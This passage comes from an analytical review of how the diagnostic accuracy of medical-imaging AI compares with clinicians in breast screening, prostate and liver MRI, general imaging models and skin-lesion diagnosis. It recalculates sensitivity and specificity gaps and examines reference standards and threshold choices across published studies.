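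A study limited to screen-detected cancers, like Leibig's, therefore favours the radiologists. Including interval cancers would probably have made Leibig's gap of +2.6 smaller and might have changed its sign. The British paper does not report specificity, which is in an earlier publication, so part of the AI's result there may come from a low threshold.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Kelly and colleagues, whose prospective test in London showed how a threshold can fail, also ran Google's system on older mammograms of 115,973 women from five British services. Google was evaluating its own product, with NHS hospitals as partners. The researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. There were 2,001 cancers. The original screening found 876, another 336 appeared between rounds, and the next round found 789. The radiologists had therefore originally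 missed more than half of the 2,001 cancers, or those cancers were not yet visible.

With this reference standard, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. The gap, first reader minus AI, is −10.4 points on sensitivity and +0.9 on specificity. The first reader was still about 0.7 points more accurate overall because so few of the women had cancer.

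The AI's lead on sensitivity should be discounted somewhat. It flagged 25% of the women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds, but it marked the place where the cancer later turned up in only 58% of those cases. Software that flags about 6% of healthy women will also flag some future patients by chance. Further tests might still find the cancer in a woman recalled for the wrong spot, but nobody can tell from old mammograms whether they would.

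A stronger comparator made less difference here than in Denmark. For invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding tissue, sensitivity was 54% for the AI, 43% for the first reader and 46% for both the second reader and the consensus. The gap was −11 percentage points against the first reader and −8 against the consensus. An extra reader adds little when there are many cancers that no reader saw. At four of the five services, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, so the two readings were not independent.

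The gap also depended on whether a woman had been screened before. Among women at their first screening, the first reader recalled 11.8% for further tests, the consensus 8.5% and the AI 7.1%, and the AI found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, the AI found the most cancers but also recalled the most women. Radiologists compare new mammograms with old ones when they can, while the AI used only the new ones. But software may gain little from old images. In the DREAM challenge, adding earlier mammograms and clinical information raised the best AUC only from 0.855 to 0.858.

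Independent studies have been less favourable to AI. In the Swiss programme, the radiologists' combined decisions found 115 of 130 cancers across all three makes of machine. The AI, using a single threshold, found 109, a gap of +4.6 points in sensitivity, and it raised far more false alarms on two of the makes.

Some new evaluations do not measure the gap between AI and radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture. The AI had an AUC of 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers together, and earlier scans made no significant difference. The researchers propose letting the AI choose which examinations get a second human reading. The AUC does not show how radiologists would have done on the same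 women.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that mammography AI went from proof of concept to randomised trials within a decade. One of those trials, Sweden's MASAI, compared radiologists who used AI with standard double reading. It did not measure AI alone, so its results can't be used to estimate the performance gap between AI and clinicians.

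### Breast MRI

Breast MRI with a contrast dye is more detailed and expensive than a mammogram, and there is much less evidence on it. A study from September 2026 tested a model on outside scans of 158 women, 21 of whom had cancer. *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI* (Hall, 2026), a trade news report, describes the model's AUC as "over 14 percent lower" than the radiologists'. The AUCs were 76.7% and 91.3%, so the model's was 14.6 percentage points lower, or 16% lower as a proportion of the radiologists' AUC. Someone who read "14 percent" as a proportion and worked back from the model's AUC would put the radiologists' at about 89% instead of 91%.

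The radiologists had a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 77.4%, compared with 90.5% and 54.7% for the model. The 4.7-point gap in sensitivity comes from a single cancer, since the radiologists found 20 of the 21 and the model found 19. The radiologists correctly cleared 106 of the 137 women without cancer and the model cleared 75, a 22.7-point gap in specificity that is too large to attribute to chance. The radiologists' accuracy was about 20 points higher, a gap well above the one in AUC.

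Part of the model's weakness may come from its training. The developers used 12,241 scans labeled with BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image looks, so the model learned to predict a radiologist's opinion, including the mistakes, rather than whether the woman had cancer. In the internal test, it separated scans that radiologists had graded low-risk from those they had graded high-risk with an AUC of 91.3%. The radiologists' AUC in the external test was also 91.3%, but the model's figure measures agreement with radiologists. The model's drop from 91.3% to 76.7% therefore reflects both new patients and a harder task, and it overstates how much the model lost by moving to another hospital.

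## Finding the gap in prostate, liver and chest imaging

Few areas of imaging have archives like those of breast screening, so researchers in other areas usually recruit radiologists to read a set of scans or reuse old hospital reports. The best-known study of prostate MRI used both methods and found a different gap between radiologists and AI with each.

### The PI-CAI study of prostate MRI

Prostate studies usually look for clinically significant cancer, meaning a tumour of Gleason grade group 2 or above on the five-step scale pathologists use to rate how aggressive a tumour looks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024) developed an AI on 9,207 scans from three Dutch centres and tested it on 1,000 scans from four centres, with biopsy and at least three years of follow-up as the reference standard. The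 paper describes this as external validation, but only the Norwegian test centre was strictly external, because the other three had also supplied training scans.

In the reader study, 62 radiologists from 20 countries each read about 100 scans from a set of 400. The AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86. When a PI-RADS grade of 3 or above counted as positive, the radiologists had an average sensitivity of 89.4% and specificity of 57.7%. The AI found 6.8% more cancers at the same specificity, or produced 50.4% fewer false positives at the same sensitivity.

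Since 133 of the 400 men had significant cancer, these results convert into accuracy:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 radiologists | 89.4% | 57.7% | 68% | |
| AI, matched on specificity | about 96% | 57.7% | about 70% | −2 |
| AI, matched on sensitivity | 89.4% | 79.0% | 82% | −14 |

Both matches are fair comparisons of the same software and the same readers. But taking the accuracy gap from the last row instead of the row before would make a simulated radiologist 12 points worse.

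The second comparison used the reports that hospital radiologists had written for all 1,000 men during routine care. Those radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 69.0%. At the same sensitivity, the AI's specificity was 68.9%, so the gap was +0.1 points. The routine radiologists were 7 points more sensitive and 11 points more specific than the readers in the study. They had the patient's history and could consult colleagues, and their reports influenced who had a biopsy. The 400 scans may also have been harder than the full 1,000.

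The abstract contradicts itself about this second comparison. The study planned a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the AI is worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 5 points. The abstract states that the study did not confirm non-inferiority, and The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* repeated this. But the interval for the difference in specificity extended only 4 points below zero, so the AI met the study's own criterion for non-inferiority.

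### SCARLET-1 and its three outside trials

A larger follow-up, SCARLET-1, appeared in *Radiology* in October 2026. Its AI, PI-CAI-2B, is a single algorithm that takes 4 to 7 minutes per scan, whereas the first study combined five algorithms and took about 30. According to the study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the development scans came from 26 cities in 14 countries and the test scans from 20 other cities, so this was a real external validation. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026), a trade news report, gives a training set of 18,471 scans and the results for three groups of men, each from an earlier trial.

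| Trial | Men | Use of MRI | AI's AUC | AI's agreement with the diagnosis | Estimate for an average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | Men with suspected cancer, 18 cities | 0.86 | 83.0% | 67.4% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | Screening in Stockholm, after a blood test | 0.89 | 87.9% | – |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | Screening in London, as a first test | 0.84 | 87.7% | 72.8% |

The difference of about −15 points between the last two columns can't safely be read as a performance gap, because the radiologists' figure is an estimate based on the 62 readers in the first study, who never saw these scans. According to the protocol, the design is unusual because between a third and two thirds of the men in each trial had no biopsy or follow-up after their scans looked clear, so nobody could say who was right about them. The researchers therefore measured agreement with the diagnosis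 each man had received, from a biopsy if he had one and otherwise from at least two expert radiologists.

The estimate starts from pairs of readings of the same scan by different radiologists. Two readers who are each right on 80% of scans, and whose errors are independent, agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²), so a benchmark built this way can be well below either reader's accuracy. The AI's 83% is its agreement with biopsies and expert panels. The 15-point lead supports the claim the researchers set out to test, that the AI agrees with the final diagnosis at least as often as an average radiologist would, but it probably exaggerates how much better the AI is.

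A secondary analysis compared the AI with the radiologists who read the scans during the trials. It covered men with biopsy results and used a threshold at which the AI had a sensitivity of 73% to 76% and a specificity of 88% to 90%. In Stockholm, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found a similar number of cancers to the radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%.

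If the AI's ranges apply to both screening trials, these results give rough gaps. In Stockholm, the AI found 26% more cancers than the radiologists, so if its sensitivity was 73% to 76%, theirs was 58% to 60%. Its false alarm rate was 10% to 12%, and theirs was less than half that. The gap is about −15 on sensitivity and more than +5 on specificity. In London, the gap is about zero on sensitivity and between −2 and −3 on specificity. Part of the Stockholm gap may come from the cut-off. The protocol counts only grades 4 and 5 as positive in screening, although men with grade 3 findings also had biopsies. If the secondary analysis used the same rule, cancers in grade 3 lesions count as misses by the radiologists even though their reports led to the diagnosis.

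The AI had its highest AUC in Stockholm, where it doubled unnecessary biopsies, and its lowest in London, where it reduced them. AUC describes the AI alone, while the gap also depends on the particular radiologists and on the thresholds that they and the AI use.

Results also varied between hospitals. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, a summary of the study, that the AUC was below 0.80 at 28% of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 32%. Chance could explain much of that spread. The PRIME men came from 18 cities, about 26 from each. If a third of them had cancer, an AUC of 0.86 would typically vary by about 0.08 either way, so sites that small would often fall below 0.80 or above 0.90 even if the software worked equally well everywhere. Image quality is a better-supported cause. The AUC was 0.88 on good scans and 0.78 on poor ones, whereas age,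 ethnicity and similar factors shifted it by only 0.02 on average.

The SCARLET-1 results also do not cover every man who has a prostate MRI. The trials excluded anyone with an earlier cancer finding, so they contain no men under active surveillance, who have regular checks instead of immediate treatment. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026), a study of another AI product in 600 patients, reports an overall AUC of 0.813 and a significantly lower one for men under surveillance.

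### Other tests of prostate software

Radiologists outperformed the AI in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), which tested a commercial product on 252 patients at six British sites. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 73%, compared with 95% and 67% for the AI. Their AUC was 0.95, and the AI's was 0.91. The researchers called the AI non-inferior because they had accepted a difference of up to 10 points, which would also cover most of the gaps in fracture and breast studies.

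The study counted patients with a clear scan and no biopsy as healthy, which favours radiologists and helps to explain their 99%. This rule is common, and *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a plan for testing PI-CAI-2B at a group of London hospitals, has a similar one. A man with no biopsy result from within three months of the scan counts as healthy if the radiologist reported no lesion or gave a score below 3. This biases sensitivity the most, because nearly all the missed cancers drop out of the count.

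The gaps from these prostate comparisons, with a positive gap favouring the radiologists, are:

| Comparison | Radiologists | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CAI, AI matched on specificity | 62 readers in a test | about −7 | 0 |
| PI-CAI, AI matched on sensitivity | 62 readers in a test | 0 | −21 |
| PI-CAI, routine care | Hospital reports | 0 | +0.1 |
| Six British sites | Hospital reports | +4 | +6 |
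| Ferreira and colleagues, grade 3 or above | Hospital reports | +4.7 | −16.3 |
| SCARLET-1, Stockholm | Trial reports | about −15 | more than +5 |
| SCARLET-1, London | Trial reports | about 0 | −2 to −3 |

In the three rows based on hospital reports, the radiologists match or exceed the AI on sensitivity. In the reader study, they trail it on whichever measure the researchers did not hold fixed. This fits the idea that testing radiologists without the patient's history understates their performance, although biased reference standards in the hospital studies would produce the same pattern.

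Two more studies show how much results depend on the patients. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* (2025) reports that a system called ProAI had an AUC of 0.93 on pooled external tests, comparable to radiologists' grades, but 0.83 on one public collection. Ward's *AI comes under scrutiny in Swedish prostate MRI study* describes an AI that was trained on a screening population and had lower specificity than radiologists.

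Experience also matters. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) had radiologists read scans with and without the PI-CAI software. Without it, their AUC was 0.882. According to Consultant360, a medical news site, the software raised AUC by 0.053 for non-experts and 0.018 for experts. These gains don't measure the gap between AI and clinicians, but they suggest that experts had much less to gain from the software.

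All these comparisons of AI with radiologists used existing scans. MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) announced a trial that will test prospectively whether AI matches expert radiologists.

### Staging liver fibrosis

Pathologists grade liver fibrosis, or scarring, from stage 1 to stage 4 (cirrhosis). Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging*, compared nine AI systems, most of them from teams in a 2025 competition, with two radiologists on the same MRI scans. The radiologists had three and eight years of experience in abdominal imaging, and neither knew the biopsy results or the patients' histories. The internal test had 120 patients, and the external one had 70 from a hospital and scanner that had supplied no training data.

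The study is useful because it reports how much the performance of both the AI and the radiologists changed between the two tests, which few others do. The table gives AUCs for telling cirrhosis from earlier stages. The scans with contrast used an injected dye.

| Reader | Internal, with contrast | External, with contrast | Internal, without contrast | External, without contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
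| Junior radiologist | 0.736 | 0.639 | 0.695 | 0.548 |
| Senior radiologist | 0.818 | 0.667 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Median AI | 0.783 | 0.611 | 0.798 | 0.587 |
| Best AI | 0.862 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.715 |

On scans with contrast, the median AI's score fell from 0.783 to 0.611. The senior radiologist's score fell almost as far, so the radiologist's lead over the AI grew only from +0.04 to +0.06. On scans without contrast, the AI's score fell by about as much but the radiologist's did not fall, and the lead went from −0.02 to +0.19. Two tests on the same patients, one with an extra set of images, therefore suggest very different effects of a move to a new hospital on the radiologist's lead.

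Some of the fall came from the patients rather than the scanner. The external hospital had a different mix of fibrosis stages, and the closer a stage is to cirrhosis, the harder it is to tell apart from it. Liu and colleagues reweighted the internal patients to match the external mix. For cirrhosis on scans with contrast, the median fall across 11 systems (the nine plus two baseline models) was 0.196. The mix of stages explained about 0.060, and about 0.137 remained. The two radiologists also found the external scans harder. They agreed with each other much less on them, with a weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.32 on scans with contrast, compared with 0.66 on the internal ones.

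The best AI had a higher AUC than the senior radiologist in three of the table's four columns and in all four parts of a second task, which was to separate stage 1 from later stages. The exception was cirrhosis on external scans without contrast, where the senior radiologist led by 0.06. None of the AI's leads was statistically significant. The external part of the second task had only five patients with stage 1, so its results are almost uninformative.

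Another problem is that Liu and colleagues chose the "best AI" separately in each column, after seeing the results. With 70 patients, chance typically moves a system's AUC for cirrhosis by about 0.07 either way. If nine equally good systems made independent errors, the top one would look about 0.11 better than it really was, which is about the size of the best AI's lead over the senior radiologist on external scans with contrast (0.780 against 0.667). The nine systems read the same patients, so their errors overlap and luck probably explains less than the full 0.11.

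A hospital has to choose its software before it sees the external results. The system with the highest internal AUC on scans with contrast, 0.862, scored 0.494 on the external scans, which is no better than guessing. The senior radiologist's external gap is +0.17 against that system and −0.11 against the system that did best on the external scans. The latter had ranked third in the internal test and was the only entry that used measurements designed by hand instead of features learned by a neural network.

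The human side of the comparison also has limits. Two radiologists cannot represent the profession, and each read the scans with contrast only about two hours after reading the same patients' scans without it. The senior radiologist did worse on the external scans with the extra images than without them, which is hard to explain except by chance or by the extra images changing the radiologist's scoring.

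### Chest images and general-purpose models

CheXNet, the pneumonia detector, and the commercial product in the fellowship exam study were built to read particular kinds of X-ray. Chatbots that accept images can attempt any diagnosis, and people have asked more often how they compare with radiologists as doctors and patients have started to use them.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave 50 difficult images to four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models. Each had to name the single most specific diagnosis, earning one mark for an exact answer and half a mark for a partly correct one. The researchers searched public datasets for copies of the images and found none, so the test resembles an external validation, although nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on.

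The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%, and the other three scored between 1% and 23%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort made little difference. On the chest cases, the radiologists scored 80%, the trainees 54% and GPT-5 32%, but there were fewer than ten such cases.

The trainees' overall score of 45% conflicts with their scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, because an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the three scores by the number of images gives about 56%, which puts the trainees about 26 points ahead of GPT-5 rather than 15. The same calculation gives GPT-5's published 30%, but it gives the radiologists 87% instead of the published 83%.

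The 53-point gap between radiologists and GPT-5 is no basis for setting the accuracy of an ordinary simulated expert. Datta and colleagues chose images that separate novices from experts, and every image showed an abnormality, so the test could not measure specificity. Guessing one diagnosis among thousands is also almost always wrong, whereas guessing between "disease" and "no disease" is right half the time. The models date from August 2025 and their makers have replaced them several times since, so GPT-5's 30% accuracy describes AI at that time, not the present gap.

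A different kind of general model appeared in *Science* in September 2026. RADAR, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital, reads only abdominal CT scans with contrast, but looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the body. Its developers report in the abstract of *RADAR* that they trained it on more than 400,000 scans and the accompanying radiologists' reports, without labelling the scans by hand. The method matches each organ on the scan with the part of the report that describes it. To check for a finding, the model measures whether the image of the organ is a closer match to a phrase saying the finding is present or to one saying it is absent.

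Sina's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese press report, gives more detailed results, with an average AUC of 0.913 in the internal test and about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals. The small fall is encouraging, but each outside hospital could test only 68 to 136 of the 146 findings, so the two averages cover different sets of findings. If the hospitals' own reports also supplied the reference standard for most findings, the AUC partly measures agreement with radiologists. In two groups of patients with diagnoses confirmed by pathology, the AUC for four cancers ranged from 0.891 to 0.984.

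In the reader study, RADAR's average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists, who came from 14 hospitals, and lower than that of three senior ones. A simulated expert based on the average of all 26 would almost certainly be less accurate than RADAR, while one based on the three senior radiologists would be more accurate. With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10%.

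Sina also describes PANDA, an earlier DAMO model that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans without contrast, where radiologists do not normally expect to see it. In the records of 20,530 people, PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. This benefited those patients, but measuring a performance gap also requires counting the lesions that doctors found and PANDA missed.

### What reverses the gap

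In several of these studies the gap changes sign when one condition changes and the rest stay nearly the same.

| Condition | Comparison | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Accuracy, hospital radiologists and licensed prostate software: grade 3 or above, then grade 5 only | +2 points | −7.5 points |
| Site | Specificity, trial radiologists and PI-CAI-2B: Stockholm, then London | more than +5 points | −2 to −3 points |
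| Site | AUC, junior liver radiologist and median AI, with contrast: internal, then external | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Seniority | AUC, liver radiologists and median AI, internal, with contrast: junior, then senior | −0.05 | +0.04 |

The site rows are less controlled comparisons than the others because changing the hospital also changes the patients and, in the Stockholm and London trials, the radiologists. The median AI can also be a different team's system in each test.

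The effects of changing the reader and the hospital can add up. For cirrhosis on scans without contrast, the junior radiologist scored 0.10 below the median AI in the internal test, while the senior radiologist scored 0.19 above it in the external test, a total shift of 0.29.

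## Finding the gap in skin lesion diagnosis

A doctor can judge a skin lesion from a photograph on a website, so dermatology has some of the largest reader studies in medical imaging. The main one from 2026 had 652 physicians, compared with 62 radiologists in the PI-CAI study of prostate MRI. With so many readers, researchers can measure how the gap between clinicians and AI changes with experience. The gap also depends heavily on the question the readers answered and the kind of picture they saw.

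### Two questions and two kinds of picture

In the simpler task, the reader decides whether a lesion is benign or malignant, or whether it is a melanoma (a dangerous cancer of the pigment cells) or a harmless mole. In the harder task, the reader names the diagnosis, usually from a list of five to nine. Someone who mistakes a mole for a harmless wart-like growth gets the simpler task right and the harder one wrong.

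The pictures are either clinical photographs, which show what the naked eye sees, or dermoscopic images. A dermoscope magnifies and lights the lesion so that structures just beneath the surface become visible. Doctors need training to interpret these structures.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) collected 53 comparisons on skin lesions published up to August 2022. AI did better than the clinicians in 19 of the 31 studies that used dermoscopic images and worse in three. It did better in six of the 14 studies that used clinical photographs and worse in four.

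Those are different studies with different readers, but one study in the review, by Li and colleagues, tested the same software and the same 11 readers on both kinds of image. On clinical photographs, the software had an accuracy of 83.0% and the readers 79.5%, a gap of −3.5 percentage points. On dermoscopic images, the software had 88.7% and the readers 89.6%, a gap of +0.9. The readers gained 10 points from the dermoscope and the software gained 6. However, there were only 106 dermoscopic images, so the readers' lead on them amounts to one image.

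### The pooled gap in 19 dermoscopy studies

Salinas and colleagues pooled the 19 studies that used dermoscopic images, involved a yes-or-no question and reported enough data. They compared AI with all the clinicians together, then with three groups of them.

| Readers | Studies | Readers' sensitivity | Readers' specificity | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
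|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 19 | 79.8% | 73.6% | 87.0% | 77.1% | −7.2 | −3.5 |
| Generalists | 5 | 64.6% | 72.8% | 92.5% | 66.5% | −27.9 | +6.3 |
| Non-expert dermatologists | 14 | 76.4% | 67.1% | 85.4% | 78.5% | −9.0 | −11.4 |
| Expert dermatologists | 16 | 84.2% | 74.4% | 86.3% | 78.4% | −2.1 | −4.0 |

All the differences were statistically significant, but the reviewers called AI and the experts clinically comparable. The AI's figures differ between rows because each row draws on different studies.

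Generalists have a higher specificity than the AI partly because they flag fewer lesions. In one study of melanoma on the palms and soles, two general physicians found 42% of the melanomas with a specificity of 91%, while two experienced dermatologists found 95% with a specificity of 69%. Accuracy hides the missed cancers, as it does in breast screening. If one lesion in ten is malignant, the pooled figures imply an accuracy of 72% for generalists, 69% for the AI tested alongside them, and 68% for non-expert dermatologists. Generalists have the highest accuracy, although they miss 35 of every 100 cancers, compared with 24 for non-expert dermatologists.

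The review describes in words how the results differed between internal and external tests. The AI had better sensitivity in external tests and better specificity in internal ones. Dermatologists had about the same sensitivity in both and better specificity in external tests. In external tests, the sensitivity gap therefore shifts towards the AI and the specificity gap towards the dermatologists. The AI would show this pattern if its scores in external tests ran too high for the old threshold, but this is only a guess because the internal and external studies tested different software. All five generalist studies used internal tests, so the −27.9 is not an external gap.

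The quality of the evidence is mixed. Only 14 of the 53 studies had an external test, and 27 relied on expert consensus for some of their diagnoses. The reviewers also treated several results from the same study as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow.

### Early tests on familiar and unfamiliar images

Most early comparisons favoured the AI. Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues reviewed 19 of them in 2021 and found that AI at least equalled the clinicians in every one. Almost all of these studies showed clinicians a single image of each lesion, and most tested the AI on held-out images from the same source as its training data.

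In *Systematic outperformance of 112 dermatologists in multiclass skin cancer image classification* (Maron, Weichenthal and colleagues, 2019), dermatologists from 13 German university hospitals judged 300 dermoscopic images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They distinguished benign from malignant lesions with a sensitivity of 74.4% and a specificity of 59.8%. At the same sensitivity, the AI had a specificity of 91.3%, which was 31.5 points higher.

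When dermatologists had to choose among five diagnoses, their average sensitivity was 56.5% and their average specificity 89.2%. At the same sensitivity, the AI's specificity was 98.8%. The specificity gap shrank to −9.6 percentage points mainly because high specificity is easy to achieve with five options. Random guessing among five equally common diagnoses gives a specificity of 80% and a sensitivity of 20%. Salinas and colleagues classify the test as internal, so neither gap shows how the AI would compare with dermatologists on images from elsewhere.

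Another 2019 study in the review, by Tschandl and colleagues, gives some idea of the gap. It used a 2018 software competition run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which maintains a large public archive of skin images. The 139 competing algorithms and 511 human readers from 63 countries sorted images into seven categories. The 27 experts with more than ten years' experience got 18.8 of every 30 images right (63%), and the three best algorithms got 25.4 right (85%), a gap of −22 percentage points (experts minus algorithms).

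About a fifth of the 1,511 test images came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which had supplied none of the training images. The experts trailed the best algorithms by 3.6% on these images, compared with 11.4% on images from familiar sources. These percentages must use a different measure from the 22 points, since an overall gap cannot be larger than both of its parts. Still, the AI's lead was clearly smaller on images from new sources, by about two thirds. Salinas and colleagues classify the whole study as internal, which obscures this difference.

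The following year's competition was harder. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a set meant to resemble clinical practice. Combalia and colleagues compared the algorithms with 18 expert dermatologists on nine categories, one of which contained only diagnoses absent from the training images. The algorithms recognised 1% of the lesions in that category and the dermatologists 26%. Averaged over all nine categories, the dermatologists scored about 8 points lower than the algorithms, and without the unfamiliar category they would have scored 12 points lower. An AI cannot name a disease that was missing from its training data, so adding rare diagnoses to a test usually favours the clinicians.

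### Tests closer to practice

Dermatologists normally see the patient as well as the magnified lesion. *Man against machine reloaded* (2019) measured how some of that extra information affects their diagnoses. In the study, 96 dermatologists judged 100 lesions, first from the dermoscopic image alone and then with a close-up photograph and patient details added. The Salinas review reports that the AI, a commercial product tested externally, had a sensitivity of 95.0% and a specificity of 76.7%.

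| Information given to the dermatologists | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic image only | 83.8% | 77.6% | −11.2 | +0.9 |
| With close-up photograph and patient details | 90.6% | 82.4% | −4.4 | +5.7 |

The AI's percentages imply 40 malignant and 60 benign lesions. With that mix, the extra information is enough to reverse the accuracy gap, from −4 to +2, though some of the improvement could come from seeing the same lesions a second time.

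A Korean study found a larger difference between a reader test and the clinic. *Assessment of deep neural networks* compared an algorithm's diagnoses with those that attending physicians had made in 10,315 cases at one hospital. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 68.2% of cases and the algorithm's in 49.2%, a gap of 19 points. In a reader test, 44 dermatologists judged images from some of these cases and performed about as well as the algorithm. Unlike the physicians, they had only the images and had not examined the patients.

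The same pattern appears when doctors diagnose remotely. In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, an algorithm named the right disease in 54.5% of cases from a hospital collection, about the same as two dermatologists (54.2%). On telemedicine cases it scored 46.5%, against 60.1% for dermatologists in an earlier study. Poor photographs were part of the problem on another set, which represented patients searching the internet for a diagnosis. The algorithm scored 43.2% on adequate images and 32.9% on inadequate ones, while physicians did about equally well on both.

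Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 studies that collected data prospectively from patients in clinics. Dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2% for melanoma, compared with 80.9% and 75.6% for AI. The gap, dermatologists minus AI, is −2.3 points on sensitivity and −0.4 on specificity, but the dermatologists' average comes from nine studies and the AI's from five, and only three studies tested both on the same lesions.

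| Study | Dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity | AI's sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menzies, expert readers | 61.8%, 85.5% | 50.9%, 94.0% | +10.9 | −8.5 |
| MacLellan | 96.6%, 29.3% | 88.1%, 78.8% | +8.5 | −49.5 |
| Winkler, 22 dermatologists | 84.2%, 72.1% | 81.6%, 88.9% | +2.6 | −16.8 |

In all three studies, the dermatologists found more melanomas and raised more false alarms than the algorithm in the table, so the sensitivity gap has the opposite sign to the pooled one. The first two studies also tested a second, less sensitive algorithm. MacLellan's specificity gap is misleading because the study counted a dermatologist's recommendation about whether to remove a lesion as a diagnosis, and doctors often remove a lesion they think is probably harmless, to be safe.

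### The 2026 study of 652 physicians

The most informative recent comparison is *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,117 cases, each with a dermoscopic image, an ordinary photograph and facts about the patient. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice. Each test had 100 cases, and readers chose among nine diagnostic categories.

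The study tested three AI systems. One was a convolutional neural network, the type of image software used in most of the earlier studies. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model, which is a large model trained on a broad collection of images before developers adapt it to particular tasks. One version received only the dermoscopic image, and the other also received the photograph and the patient's details.

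| Physicians' experience | Accuracy | Gap to older network (56.7%) | Gap to PanDerm, dermoscopy only (72.2%) | Gap to PanDerm, all information (66.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 59.1% | +2.4 | −13.1 | −7.2 |
| Less than 3 years | 68.2% | +11.5 | −4.0 | +1.9 |
| More than 10 years | 74.2% | +17.5 | +2.0 | +7.9 |
| All 652 | 65.9% | +9.2 | −6.3 | −0.4 |

Physicians with three to ten years' experience matched the best AI. The 68.2% average probably describes readers with one to three years' experience, although the abstract labels the group "less than 3 years". If everyone with under three years had averaged 68.2%, the average for all 652 could not have been as low as 65.9%. The abstract also gives the interval for the physicians' lead over the older network as −9.8 to 8.5. The second number is almost certainly missing a minus sign, since the interval as printed includes zero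 and the difference was highly significant.

The experts averaged 2 points higher than the AI, but their scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so many were lower than the AI's. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the experts' tests were below the AI's 72.2%.

Extra information made PanDerm worse, although it usually helps doctors. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because PanDerm had learned from close-up photographs, while the test photographs were more complex and taken from further away. Both versions also seemed to miss cancers on the hands and feet more often than elsewhere, perhaps because public training sets contain few examples of them.

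The gap was wider on the benign-or-malignant question. The dermoscopy-only version of PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 82% and the physicians 65%, a gap of −17 points, compared with −6.3 for the exact diagnosis on the same cases. With two options, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AI's specificity was 94% and the physicians' 65%, so their sensitivities must have been about 70% and 65%. McNulty describes the physicians as cautious, accepting false alarms to avoid missing cancers. That fits the experts, who had the highest sensitivity of anyone, but the average physician raised more false alarms than the AI and still missed slightly more cancers.

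### Three common conditions in an emergency department

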